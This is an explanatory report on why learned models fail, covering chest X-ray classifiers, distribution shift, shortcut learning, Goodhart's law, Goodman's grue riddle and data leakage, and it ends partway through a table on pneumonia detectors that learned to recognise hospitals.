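# How learned models diverge from the world: incorrect patterns, valid patterns applied too broadly, and the limits of validation

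## How a model learns patterns from past cases

A learned model is a rule for prediction that a person or a computer has drawn from past cases. Examples include neural networks that read medical images, statistical forecasts of unemployment, and a sailor's sense of how the sky predicts the afternoon's weather. A pattern in such a model is a relation between inputs and outcomes that the model uses to predict, together with the range of cases to which people apply it. A learned model can fail because a pattern was never true of the thing modelled, or because someone relies on a true pattern outside its limits. Knowing how patterns get into a model helps to tell these failures apart.

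### From labelled images to a function

Chest X-rays are a convenient example because there are large public collections from several hospitals. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a neural network on about two thirds of a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest images from 30,805 patients at the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each image has a yes-or-no label for each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia, edema (here, fluid in the lungs) and an enlarged heart. The labels come from the text of radiologists' reports, and some are wrong.

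The network, a DenseNet-121, is a function that takes an image of 320 by 320 grey values and returns 14 probabilities. It computes these in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear step, such as setting negative results to zero. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, about seven million in this case. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes the basic task of machine learning as approximating some real-world function by altering such parameters.

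To adjust the model's parameters in a useful direction, the software needs a measure of how wrong the current output is, called the loss. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, but it does not distinguish small errors from large ones, so classifiers are usually trained on a graded version. Chapagai and colleagues used cross-entropy. If the model gives a finding probability p, the loss is −log p when the finding is present and −log(1 − p) when it is absent. When pneumonia is present, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. They also multiplied the loss on positive labels by up to eight, because most findings are rare. Pneumonia appears in only 276 of the 21,834 images on which they later tested the network, so a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be right 98.7% of the time.

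Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The software takes a batch of 32 images, computes their average loss, uses calculus to find whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower that loss, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. One pass through the training images takes about 2,400 steps. The team started from weights already fitted to everyday photographs, adjusted only the last layer for two passes, and then adjusted the whole network for twelve more. Nobody wrote down what an enlarged heart looks like. Anything the network encodes about that was either in the starting weights or learned because it reduced the loss.

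### Training, tuning and test cases

A low loss on the training images is weak evidence that a network has learned a general pattern, since a large network can store the images. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment in which neural networks fitted random labels perfectly, although random labels contain nothing to learn. When trained on real labels, the same kind of network also did well on new cases. Training error alone cannot distinguish these two situations. The first is usually called overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training cases and does worse on others.

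Developers therefore keep some cases out of training. Chapagai and colleagues divided their patients into three groups, which gave 76,491 images for training, 13,795 for choosing between versions of the network and 21,834 for the final test. They used the second group to choose which version to keep (the one after the seventh pass) and to set the threshold for each finding, the probability above which the program flags an image. They did not use the test images for training or for these choices. The network reached an AUROC of 0.847 on the test images, averaged over the 14 findings. AUROC is the probability that an image with the finding gets a higher score than an image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

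The names of these groups cause confusion. *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) quotes Ripley's 1996 definitions, which machine learning still follows: a training set fits the parameters, a validation set tunes choices such as the size of the network, and a test set assesses the finished classifier. In medicine, "validation" has long meant the final assessment. A well-known 2016 paper on diabetic eye disease used the word for its test set, and a later replication had to point out the switch in terms. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, uses "tuning data" in its glossary because "validation" already has a regulatory definition. The medical usage is more helpful for judging whether to rely on a model, so "validation" here means measuring a model's error on past cases not used to fit it. External validation does the same with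 cases from another place, time or population.

### The source of the cases

An error rate on 21,834 old images matters only if it carries over to new ones. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) sets out the standard argument that it does. The argument assumes that every case is an independent draw from a fixed but unknown probability distribution over pairs of an input X and its outcome Y. We call this distribution the source, and write P for the source of the training cases. In the X-ray example, P covers everything that produces and records a case: who falls ill and comes to this hospital, which machine takes the picture, how the radiologist words the report, and how the wording becomes a label.

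The true error of a model f is its average loss over all the cases that P could produce, E_P[loss(f(X), Y)]. Nobody can compute it without knowing P. The training error usually underestimates it, but the error on fresh draws from P is a fair estimate, within a margin that shrinks as the number of draws grows.

Independence is a restrictive assumption. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that in drug discovery, chemists choose which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds are not a random sample of compounds in general. X-rays violate the assumption more mildly. The NIH patients averaged between three and four images each, and two X-rays of the same chest are far more alike than two drawn at random. This is a good reason to split the data by patient rather than by image, since otherwise a network could score well on the test by recognising chests from training.

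P has two components. P(X) is the mix of inputs, and P(Y | X), read "Y given X", is the relation, which gives the probability of each outcome for a given input. An input need not determine the outcome. If 60% of the people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, then no rule that guesses sex from height alone can be wrong less than 40% of the time at that height, however much data it was learned from.

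People often apply a model to cases from another source, called Q here. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses this notation for a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, and it was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. In an input shift, the mix of inputs changes, so Q(X) differs from P(X). For example, Maryland may have more people of the kinds that were also hard to predict in West Virginia. In a relation shift, the same input goes with different outcomes, so Q(Y | X) differs from P(Y | X). For example, people with identical demographic entries may be more likely to have a job in one state than in the other. Other authors call an input shift without a relation shift "covariate shift",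 and a relation shift without an input shift "concept shift" or "concept drift". *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) illustrates concept shift with an article that is local news for a newspaper in one city and world news for a newspaper in another.

Both shifts occur between hospitals. The beam passed through the patient from front to back in 38% of the NIH test images but in none of the Hanoi images that Chapagai and colleagues used for external validation, which is an input shift. Edema appears in about 2% of the NIH test images and 17% of those from Stanford Hospital, their other external site. Suppose that at both NIH and Stanford, some shadow is ten times as common in films with edema as in films without it. By Bayes' rule, a film with that shadow then has an 18% chance of showing edema at NIH and a 67% chance at Stanford. The relation between image and diagnosis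 differs between the two hospitals even though the disease looks the same at both.

### Internal representations

DenseNet-121 reduces an image to a list of 1,024 numbers just before its last layer. This list is an internal representation, meaning a set of numbers inside a model that encodes an input and that the model uses to produce its output. The list can be treated as a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions. For each finding, the last layer computes a score as a weighted sum, w·h + b, where h is the list, w the weights for that finding and b a constant, and converts the score to a probability. Two images whose points are very close must therefore get nearly the same probabilities for all 14 findings. Inputs that the model treats alike tend to lie close together, so researchers use these positions to see which cases a model groups together. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic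 encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, compressed the 1,024 dimensions of a chest X-ray classifier to two and plotted patients by disease, sex and race.

The scores of two images differ by w·(h − h′), so the distance between their points affects the answer only as far as it lies along the weights. The list can therefore contain information that the last layer does not use. Earlier researchers had taken a disease classifier, frozen everything but the last layer, and successfully fitted a new last layer to predict patients' race. They concluded that disease models were likely to use race in their decisions. Glocker and colleagues object that a new last layer has new weights. Its success shows that the representation contains information about race, but not whether the diagnosis depends on it.

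### Inductive bias

Past cases alone never determine what to predict for a new one. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone who has tasted six kinds knows whether each of those is tasty. Each of the other two could be tasty or not, which leaves four possibilities, all consistent with what the person has tasted.

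*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) counts the functions that fit a set of observations. With n possible inputs, k possible outcomes and m inputs observed, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit, and at any unobserved input these functions divide equally among the k outcomes. For example, if inputs and outcomes are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and 4 goes with 4, 8 with 8 and 11 with 11, most people would guess that 0 goes with 0. But the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 fits the three observations equally well, and it gives 9 when x is 0. In all, 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit these observations. If inputs and outcomes can take any value on a continuous scale, infinitely many functions fit.

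Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure arrive at one of the fitting functions and not another. In the X-ray network it has several origins. The network applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Training started from weights that suited photographs, and a penalty kept the parameters small. The team also fed in mirrored and slightly rotated copies of images with their labels unchanged, which amounts to a decision that side and tilt do not matter. (A heart on the right is a real, if rare, condition, but it is not among the 14 findings.)

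Researchers disagree about how much the counting argument proves. David Wolpert, who published early versions of it in the 1990s, concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average gives equal weight to every conceivable way the world might be, most of them patternless, and so assumes from the start that learning is impossible. They argue that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and an explicit set of candidate functions, and should be judged by how well they do relative to that set. Ebtekar and colleagues want a justification for the bias itself. They argue that past success cannot ultimately provide one, because learning which biases work is another learning problem, to which the counting argument also applies. They propose a preference for short computer programs. Neither group disputes that some bias has to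 come from outside the data.

In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) observe that a developer has an intended function in mind but can only partly steer which function training finds among those that fit the data. They recall a pneumonia detector that picked up on a metal token that technicians place on the patient. This shortcut reflected how hospitals take the images rather than the state of the lungs.

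### Three questions about any learned model

When Chapagai and colleagues tested their network at Stanford, it still ranked images fairly well. AUROC fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford over the eight findings labelled at both hospitals. In Hanoi, over ten findings, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because panels of radiologists had labelled those images more carefully. The thresholds transferred poorly to Stanford, where the network flagged one in 121 edema cases, compared with 42% at NIH.

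The network may have learned an incorrect pattern for edema, or a valid one with a cut-off that suits only the hospital where the team chose it. Could anyone measure this mismatch, preferably before patients depend on the network, by examining the 1,024 numbers inside it or by studying its errors? And what, if anything, did passing the test on 21,834 images where it was developed show about how well it would work at Stanford?

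These questions also arise in human learning. Freeborn applies one account of learning to neural networks, to a child who can tell unfamiliar dogs from unfamiliar cats, to an athlete who catches a ball without knowing any physics, and to Kepler, who summarized Tycho Brahe's long record of planetary positions with an ellipse. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, a paper on human inference that Brooker (2019) discusses, separates the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they use it, much as P differs from Q. An environment is "kind" if the two settings match closely and "wicked" if they do not. Every past morning supports the rule that the Sun rises, but Ebtekar and colleagues note that the Sun may one day swell and engulf the Earth, and the rule would then fail.

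## The difference between an incorrect pattern and a valid pattern applied too broadly

The rule that the Sun rises every morning will fail only in the distant future, if ever. The belief that people need more psychiatric care at full moon is wrong. Bell and Wang class it as an illusory correlation, meaning one that people perceive although the data do not contain it. Both can lead to false predictions, but the sunrise rule, unlike the lunar belief, is true within limits and fails only when someone applies it beyond them.

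### Relation, application and scope

The scope of a pattern such as "wind gets faster with height" is the set of cases in which it holds. People can rely on the pattern as long as they apply it only within its scope. The pattern is incorrect if its scope does not cover even the kind of cases from which the model learned it. It is overextended if its scope covers those cases but people also apply it outside that scope.

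Few learned relations are exact, so "holds" also needs a definition. A workable definition is that a relation holds if its average error over the cases is below a limit the users set in advance and lower than the error of guessing without the input. The second condition rules out a program that always answers "no pneumonia", which is nearly always right but contains no relation between image and disease.

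Because S is not known in advance, people discover parts of it by testing the relation on cases that differ from the training cases in some known way.

### Three tests

The least demanding test of a pattern is to check it on new cases from the same source. Bell and Wang plot an example in which air quality seems to follow the phase of the moon, but the link disappears in a new sample. A pattern that fails this test is a chance pattern, which appeared only because of which cases were in the original sample.

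If the relation holds on fresh cases, the next step is to change how people select, measure or record the cases without changing the thing being studied. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) recounts a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, even though rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint. Once the researchers controlled for smell, the apparent colour vision disappeared, although the colours had not changed. A pattern that fails in this way is a shortcut. For an X-ray network, the equivalent test would be to X-ray the same patient twice with the hospital's metal token in different places.

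The last test changes the conditions of the thing being modeled. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) mentions that wind speed has one relation to height near the ground and another above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, where friction with the ground slows the air. Someone who learned the relation from instruments on masts and used it to predict the wind at an airliner's cruising height would get it wrong. This is a valid pattern applied too broadly, since every mast reading could be accurate and the relation could be true at mast height.

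| Test | What changes | What a failure marks | What the pattern was true of | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh cases | Only which cases are in the sample | Chance pattern | The sample | Air quality follows the moon in one sample and not in the next |
| New collection | How people select, measure or record cases | Shortcut | The dataset and its source | A metal token on the film predicts pneumonia |
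| New conditions | The thing itself | Overextended pattern | The thing, within limits | A curve for wind speed near the ground fails above the boundary layer |

The order matters because each result is hard to interpret without the one before it. If a network fails at a second hospital and nobody has tested it on new patients from the first, the failure could be due to overfitting rather than the change of hospital.

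In practice, moving a model to a new place usually changes several things at once. NIH and Stanford differ in their machines, the wording of their reports and their patients. The network of Chapagai and colleagues missed nearly all the edema at Stanford, but this doesn't show which kind of failure occurred, although statistical methods can split a drop in accuracy into parts. To run the tests cleanly, an experimenter must be able to hold something fixed, as the researchers did with the colours of the maze.

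### Four levels of decision rules

Failures like that of the rats were familiar long before deep learning. Psychologists speak of the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner's posture. Geirhos and colleagues gathered many such cases under the name of shortcut learning and placed shortcuts in a scheme of four levels, each contained in the one before:

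1. all possible decision rules, most of which solve nothing
2. rules that give the right answers on the training cases
3. rules that also give the right answers on new cases from the same source
4. the intended solution, which keeps working when the cases come from elsewhere

They illustrate the scheme with a small experiment. They trained a simple three-layer network, with no built-in knowledge of images, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they put the shapes in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where stars appear and nothing useful about their shape.

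A rule that answers "star" whenever it finds a white pixel stays at the first level, since moons have white pixels too. At least three rules reach the third level. They classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller. No test on pictures from the same source can separate these three. The location rule failed the test with moved shapes, and the pixel-count rule would fail a test with shapes of random size. A convolutional network, such as the one for X-rays, would have avoided the location rule by design, so the tested network's inductive bias, not the data, determined which of the three it learned.

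The fresh-case test separates the second level from the third. All other failures fall between the third level and the fourth, and Geirhos and colleagues do not divide them further. They call any rule that works on cases from the same source but fails on others a shortcut, which is broader than the meaning in the table. In their best-known example, networks that recognise cows in pastures often fail on a cow at the beach, because they have learned to rely on the grass. Cows do stand on grass, though, and Geirhos and colleagues observe that many shortcuts rest on natural relationships of this kind. Even a fair sample of the world's cows would include a lot of grass, so collecting the photographs differently would weaken the pattern without removing it. By the three tests it is mostly an overextended pattern, though photographers may have strengthened it by favouring cows in meadows.

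Texture is another valid pattern that networks applied too broadly. Standard networks of the time classified a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin as an elephant. Skin texture is a real feature of elephants and is often enough to identify one in ordinary photographs, but the networks wrongly treated it as all that makes something an elephant.

Geirhos and colleagues also warn that shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by several orders of magnitude. One reason, as the table shows, is that a shortcut already passes the fresh-case test, and more cases from the same source only repeat that test with greater precision.

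### Whether a shortcut is false

The pneumonia detector that picked up on the metal token is harder to classify than the cow example. According to Geirhos and colleagues, it had learned to identify a film's hospital system with near-perfect accuracy and combined this with the pneumonia rate there. Suppose that half the films come from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia, and half from one where 1% do. A program that uses only the token to score every film from the first hospital higher would reach an AUROC of 0.78 on the pooled films. Within either hospital, it would do no better than guessing because it would give every patient the same score.

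The program's pattern is arguably true. Films with the first hospital's token show pneumonia thirty times as often, and next month's films from the same two hospitals will very probably do so too. On this view, the pattern is valid for these two hospitals as they now work, and the mistake was applying it to a third. A shortcut would then be another valid pattern applied too broadly.

The argument for calling the pattern false is that people want the program to detect a lung disease, and moving a piece of metal changes nothing in anyone's lungs. On this view, the pattern holds in the dataset but doesn't describe the disease, so it was incorrect even for the patients it came from.

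The two views agree on every film and every diagnosis but differ on what the model is a model of, so more images will not settle the disagreement. Geirhos and colleagues accept that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", since smelling the paint was a perfectly good solution for a rat looking for its reward.

Still, whether a shortcut is an incorrect pattern or a valid one applied too broadly usually depends on what the model is used for. A doctor at the first hospital sees only that hospital's patients, and the token doesn't distinguish between them, so restricting the pattern to where it is true leaves the doctor with nothing useful. That is a good reason to count a shortcut as an incorrect pattern whenever the model is supposed to describe the patient. An insurer who wants to know how many pneumonia claims each hospital will send next month could reasonably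 keep the pattern.

### What researchers call spurious

Machine learning researchers have no agreed rule for such cases. In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other and it comes from chance or from a third factor that affects both. Bell and Wang looked for papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and sorted 287 of them by their objections to the correlations they discussed. Only 12 papers, or 4%, used the causal definition. In 44% the objection was that the correlation does not generalize to other data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that relying on it does harm, and in 18% that a human would not use it. The shares overlap because a paper could give several reasons.

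All four complaints apply to the metal token. It has no bearing on the lungs, it fails at new hospitals, no physician would use it, and a wrong diagnosis can hurt someone. For other patterns, only some of the complaints apply. Much online abuse targets minorities, so words for those groups do correlate with abusive comments, and Bell and Wang describe this correlation as true and stable. But a filter that relies on it will also flag harmless comments that contain the word "gay" or "lesbian", so the overall correlation does harm even though it generalizes well. The human standard, which rejects patterns a person wouldn't use, can also rule out useful ones. If a network found a real sign of disease that no radiologist had noticed, a researcher who applied that standard would have to call it spurious, even though finding such signs is part of the reason for building the network.

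The causal definition does not match the three tests either. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither affects the other, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it reflects a stable natural process, and someone could forecast changes in the tide fairly well from a light meter. The relation should hold on other nights and with another make of meter, so it is a valid pattern for prediction. It is applied too broadly if someone uses it to try to control the tide, since floodlights on the beach will not raise the sea.

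The token and pneumonia are also linked through a third thing, the hospital. The hospital is less dependable than the moon's regular motion, because it can buy new tokens or open a respiratory ward at any time. Knowing that a pattern is not causal is therefore a reason to look for what keeps it stable, but not a sufficient reason to reject it.

The most common complaint, that a correlation does not generalize, means little until somebody names the range of data to which it should generalize. Bell and Wang point out that researchers rarely do this. The range cannot be all possible data, because that includes data in which the correlation is absent, and every correlation would then be spurious.

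### Models that are too simple and measures that stop working

Manheim and Garrabrant describe similar limits in their work on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its connection with a goal once people use it to guide decisions. G is the goal, M is a measurable stand-in for it, and people select the cases in which M is at least some threshold. In what they call extremal failure, the selection itself leads people to unusual cases, because cases with a very high M may be unlike the ordinary ones in which M and G went together. They describe two ways this can happen.

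A learned rule can fail on new cases because it is too simple for the true relation. The relation is the same everywhere, but people have learned only an approximation that fits the cases they have seen. Suppose the true relation is y = x + 0.01x³, and every observation so far has x between 0 and 1. The rule y = x is then within about 1% of the true value in that range. At x = 10, the true value is 20 and the rule gives 10. Manheim and Garrabrant mention this situation, in which someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher terms are small in the observed range, and then selects cases in which those terms are large.

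The other route is a change of regime, in which the measure is correct in some regions only. Their simplest version has two formulas:

G = M + b₁ when M ≤ a
G = M + b₂ when M > a

Someone who has seen only cases below a can learn the upper formula perfectly and still be wrong by b₂ − b₁ in every case above a. The wind above the boundary layer is an example.

This kind of regime change fits the definition of an overextended pattern exactly, since the relation was fully correct within its scope. The oversimple model is less clear, because whether it "holds" depends on the margin of error, which has to be stated. If no error is allowed, y = x is incorrect everywhere except zero, but nearly every useful formula is also incorrect by that standard, including the textbook one for the period of a pendulum. With a margin of 1%, the scope of y = x runs from 0 to about 1, and with a margin of 10% it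 runs to about 3.3. The rule is valid within that scope, and using it at x = 10 overextends it. If the users needed accuracy to one part in a million, the same rule would be incorrect for most of the cases it came from.

Manheim and Garrabrant add a variant that has features of both categories in the table. An instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. The relation between measured wind speed and storm damage then changes at that speed, although the relation between the actual wind and the damage does not. This is better described as an overextended pattern than as a shortcut, because below that speed the reading does reflect the wind and the pattern is valid. It resembles a shortcut in that its limit comes from the instrument used to record the cases.

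The two routes also differ in whether the old data can reveal the problem. Very precise measurements between 0 and 1 could reveal the cubic term, which contributes 0.01 at x = 1. In the two-formula example, measurements below a provide no information about b₂, however precise they are.

### The grue objection

A sceptic could reply that the distinction is a matter of wording. If a curve describes wind speed correctly only near the ground, a person who uses it at cruising height is in effect assuming that it holds at every height. That assumption is false, so the overextended pattern was an incorrect one. Conversely, any false pattern that fitted the past cases becomes true if somebody adds "in the cases examined so far". Whether a failure counts as one kind or the other would then depend on how people write down the scope.

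Rules for writing scopes, the obvious defence, are difficult to lay down, as the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* presents his argument using the colour of emeralds. Choose a future time t, and call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. All the emeralds examined so far are green, and they are also grue because someone examined them before t. These observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. For an emerald first examined after t, the first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue.

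A ban on generalizations that mention particular times or places does not rule out "grue", because whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words are treated as basic. Goodman shows this with a companion word, "bleen". A thing is "bleen" if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen". The two vocabularies are exactly symmetrical, so no rule about the form of a definition can justify preferring one of them.

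Now suppose that emeralds first examined after t turn out to be blue. An English speaker would say that "emeralds are green" was true of the earlier stones but that people applied it too broadly. A speaker of the other language would say that all emeralds are grue, before t and after, and that people who expected green ones held a false theory that later emeralds would be bleen. The two speakers agree about every stone but disagree about whether the mistake was to apply a valid pattern too broadly or to hold an incorrect one.

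Goodman explained the preference for "green" by describing how people in fact choose between hypotheses, since he took Hume to have shown that induction cannot be justified from first principles. One word is better entrenched than another if people have used it, or words that apply to the same things, in many more past predictions. When two conflicting hypotheses have the same record, the one with the better entrenched words overrides the other. People may project a hypothesis onto new cases if it has some support, no counterexamples and some unexamined cases, and if it overrides every hypothesis that conflicts with it. Because "green" is better entrenched than "grue", people may project "all emeralds are green" but not "all emeralds are grue".

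Critics find Goodman's appeal to entrenchment too vague and too conservative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* cites Paul Teller, who in 1969 called entrenchment "a crude measure" and objected that science could never confirm anything new if it relied on it, because a new term has no record of past predictions. Goodman's theory partly answers this objection, because a new word can inherit entrenchment from an older one it derives from, but this helps more with a term for a new kind of microscope than with a term for a wholly new idea.

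The objection about novelty is stronger for neural networks, because their internal features often correspond to no word and so have no history of use in human predictions. A network that starts from weights fitted to photographs has something loosely like entrenchment, because its features have already been used in one set of predictions. But those predictions were about things like cats and cars, so they are weak evidence of how well the features will work for lungs.

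### Why the distinction is still useful

People who build or use models don't need to solve Goodman's riddle, because the failures call for different repairs. If a pattern arose by chance, developers should drop it and collect more cases or fit a simpler model. If the model learned a shortcut, they have to change the training data, for example by covering the token on every film or choosing films so that pneumonia is equally common at each hospital. If a valid pattern was applied too broadly, they should keep it and either mark where it stops holding or find out what replaces it beyond that point. Narrowing the scope of the token pattern would leave a program that cannot tell patients apart, and discarding the wind curve because it fails at cruising height would deprive house builders of a good guide.

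A valid pattern applied too broadly and an incorrect pattern can both be called false universal claims, but only the first has a restricted version that is true and useful. This difference does not depend on how we describe the failures. To be useful, a restricted version must let people tell whether a new case falls inside it before they know the outcome. "Near the ground" meets this condition, unlike "wherever the curve is right", which would rescue any pattern. People should also be able to draw the boundary from one set of cases and check it on another, since otherwise they could redraw it after each failure.

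These requirements do not rule out "grue". It is easy to tell whether someone examined a stone before t, and nobody can check that boundary until t arrives. People therefore do what Goodman described and look for limits in terms that have worked before, such as height, age or the type of scanner.

The easiest repair to try for the edema cases at Stanford is a new threshold. It will work if the network still gives films with edema higher scores than films without it, because then the relation is valid there and only the old threshold was specific to NIH. If the network cannot rank Stanford's films with edema above those without it, no threshold will help, and the developers have to examine the relation itself.

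## Patterns that were never true of the thing modelled

If a relation is wrong even for the patients it came from, the developers need to know how the model learned it before they can fix it. The usual causes are chance, leakage and shortcuts. Collecting more cases from the same source removes a chance pattern, but it helps with only some leaks and leaves a shortcut in place.

### The best of 100 useless rules

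Suppose someone writes 100 rules for predicting coin tosses and tries each on the same 1,000 recorded tosses. Every rule is useless, so each is right half the time on average. The number of right answers varies from rule to rule, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 16. The distribution is close to a bell curve, and the highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best rule will therefore get about 540 tosses right, or 54%. On 1,000 new tosses, it will get about 500 right.

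Someone who sees only the best-performing rule can easily mistake it for a discovery, because a single rule chosen in advance would get 540 or more right only about once in 160 tries. With 100 rules, the chance that at least one does so is almost half.

On average, the best of K useless rules tried on n cases beats 50% by at most √(ln K / 2n). This limit is 4.8 percentage points for 100 rules and 1,000 cases, and only 8.3 for a million rules on the same number of cases. Adding cases has a much larger effect. With 100,000 cases, the standard deviation of a useless rule's score falls from 1.6 percentage points to 0.16, and the best of the 100 rules scores about 50.4%. A rule that is right 55% of the time would still score about 55%. It would lose to the best of the 100 useless rules about a quarter of the time on 1,000 cases, and practically never on 100,000.

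Overfitting in a neural network is the same process on a much larger scale, since training searches through far more than 100 candidates.

### Leakage

Suppose the same person picks the winning rule using all 1,000 tosses and only then sets aside 300 of them at random as a test. The rule was right on 540 of the 1,000 tosses, so it will be right on about 162 of the 300, and its test score will again be about 54%. This is leakage, which means that training or testing uses information that won't be available when the model is used.

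Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types of leakage. Four are failures to keep training and test cases separate: having no test set, preparing the data using all cases, choosing variables using all cases (the coin-tosser's mistake), and having copies of the same case in both sets. Copies can end up in both sets when a team duplicates rare positive cases to balance the data before splitting it. In three other types, the test cases differ from those the claim is about because they date from before the training cases, come from the same people as the training cases, or are an unrepresentative sample. One autism study, for example, left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

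In the remaining type, the model is given a variable it should not have. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. People who take these drugs usually do have high blood pressure, since doctors prescribe them after diagnosing it. But the variable doesn't help with a new patient, who has neither a diagnosis nor a prescription.

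More data helps with only some of these errors. In the coin example, it reduces both the effect of luck and the leak that hides it, but a column of prescriptions would be just as misleading in a database of a million patients.

Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that had found leakage in their own fields. In 2023 they had 22 reviews from 17 fields, covering 294 affected papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, covering 648 affected papers. A review in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers. Two radiology reviews found them in 16 of 62 papers and 39 of 50, so the rate depends a good deal on which papers the reviewers choose and what they look for.

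The total counts only known cases in fields where somebody looked, so it gives no overall rate. It is probably far too low, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code, where many of these errors are. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call a figure of about 650 "a vast underestimate" in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*.

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine learning models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four papers that made this comparison. Three used data whose missing values had been filled in using the training and test cases together, and the fourth used variables that stood in for the outcome. After they corrected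 the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. Reading the papers alone would not have revealed any of these errors.

### How a hospital came to predict pneumonia

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly enough to include a 2018 study of pneumonia detection, which they class as sampling bias. In this report's terms, the networks in that study learned a shortcut, because everything they used, including signs of where an X-ray came from, would still be present in new X-rays from the same hospitals.

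*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films, 1.2% of the NIH films and 1.0% of the Indiana films. The difference was partly real, because most of the Mount Sinai films showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and partly a result of the labelling, which at Mount Sinai counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist explicitly raised it as a possibility.

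They trained a DenseNet-121, the design Chapagai and colleagues used, on films from NIH and Mount Sinai together. It reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new films from the two hospitals and 0.815 on films from Indiana. Training on both hospitals hardly changed how well the network could tell sick patients from healthy ones within either hospital. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's test films alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone, while networks trained only on films from the hospital where they were tested scored 0.802 and 0.750 respectively.

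The pooled score is so much higher because, in most of the pairs that a pooled AUROC compares, the film with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without came from NIH. Ranking the films by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each film came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films. Maps of the image areas that influenced its answers highlighted the metal token that marks left or right. This finding concerns the network that identified hospitals, though later accounts often attribute it to the pneumonia detector. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided the image into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each sufficient to identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty.

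A network may be able to recognise the hospital without using it to detect pneumonia. To test whether pneumonia detectors use it, Zech and colleagues trained a network on each of five groups of 20,000 patients. Half the patients in each group came from each hospital, and the overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied between groups.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on new films from both | AUROC in Indiana |
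|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

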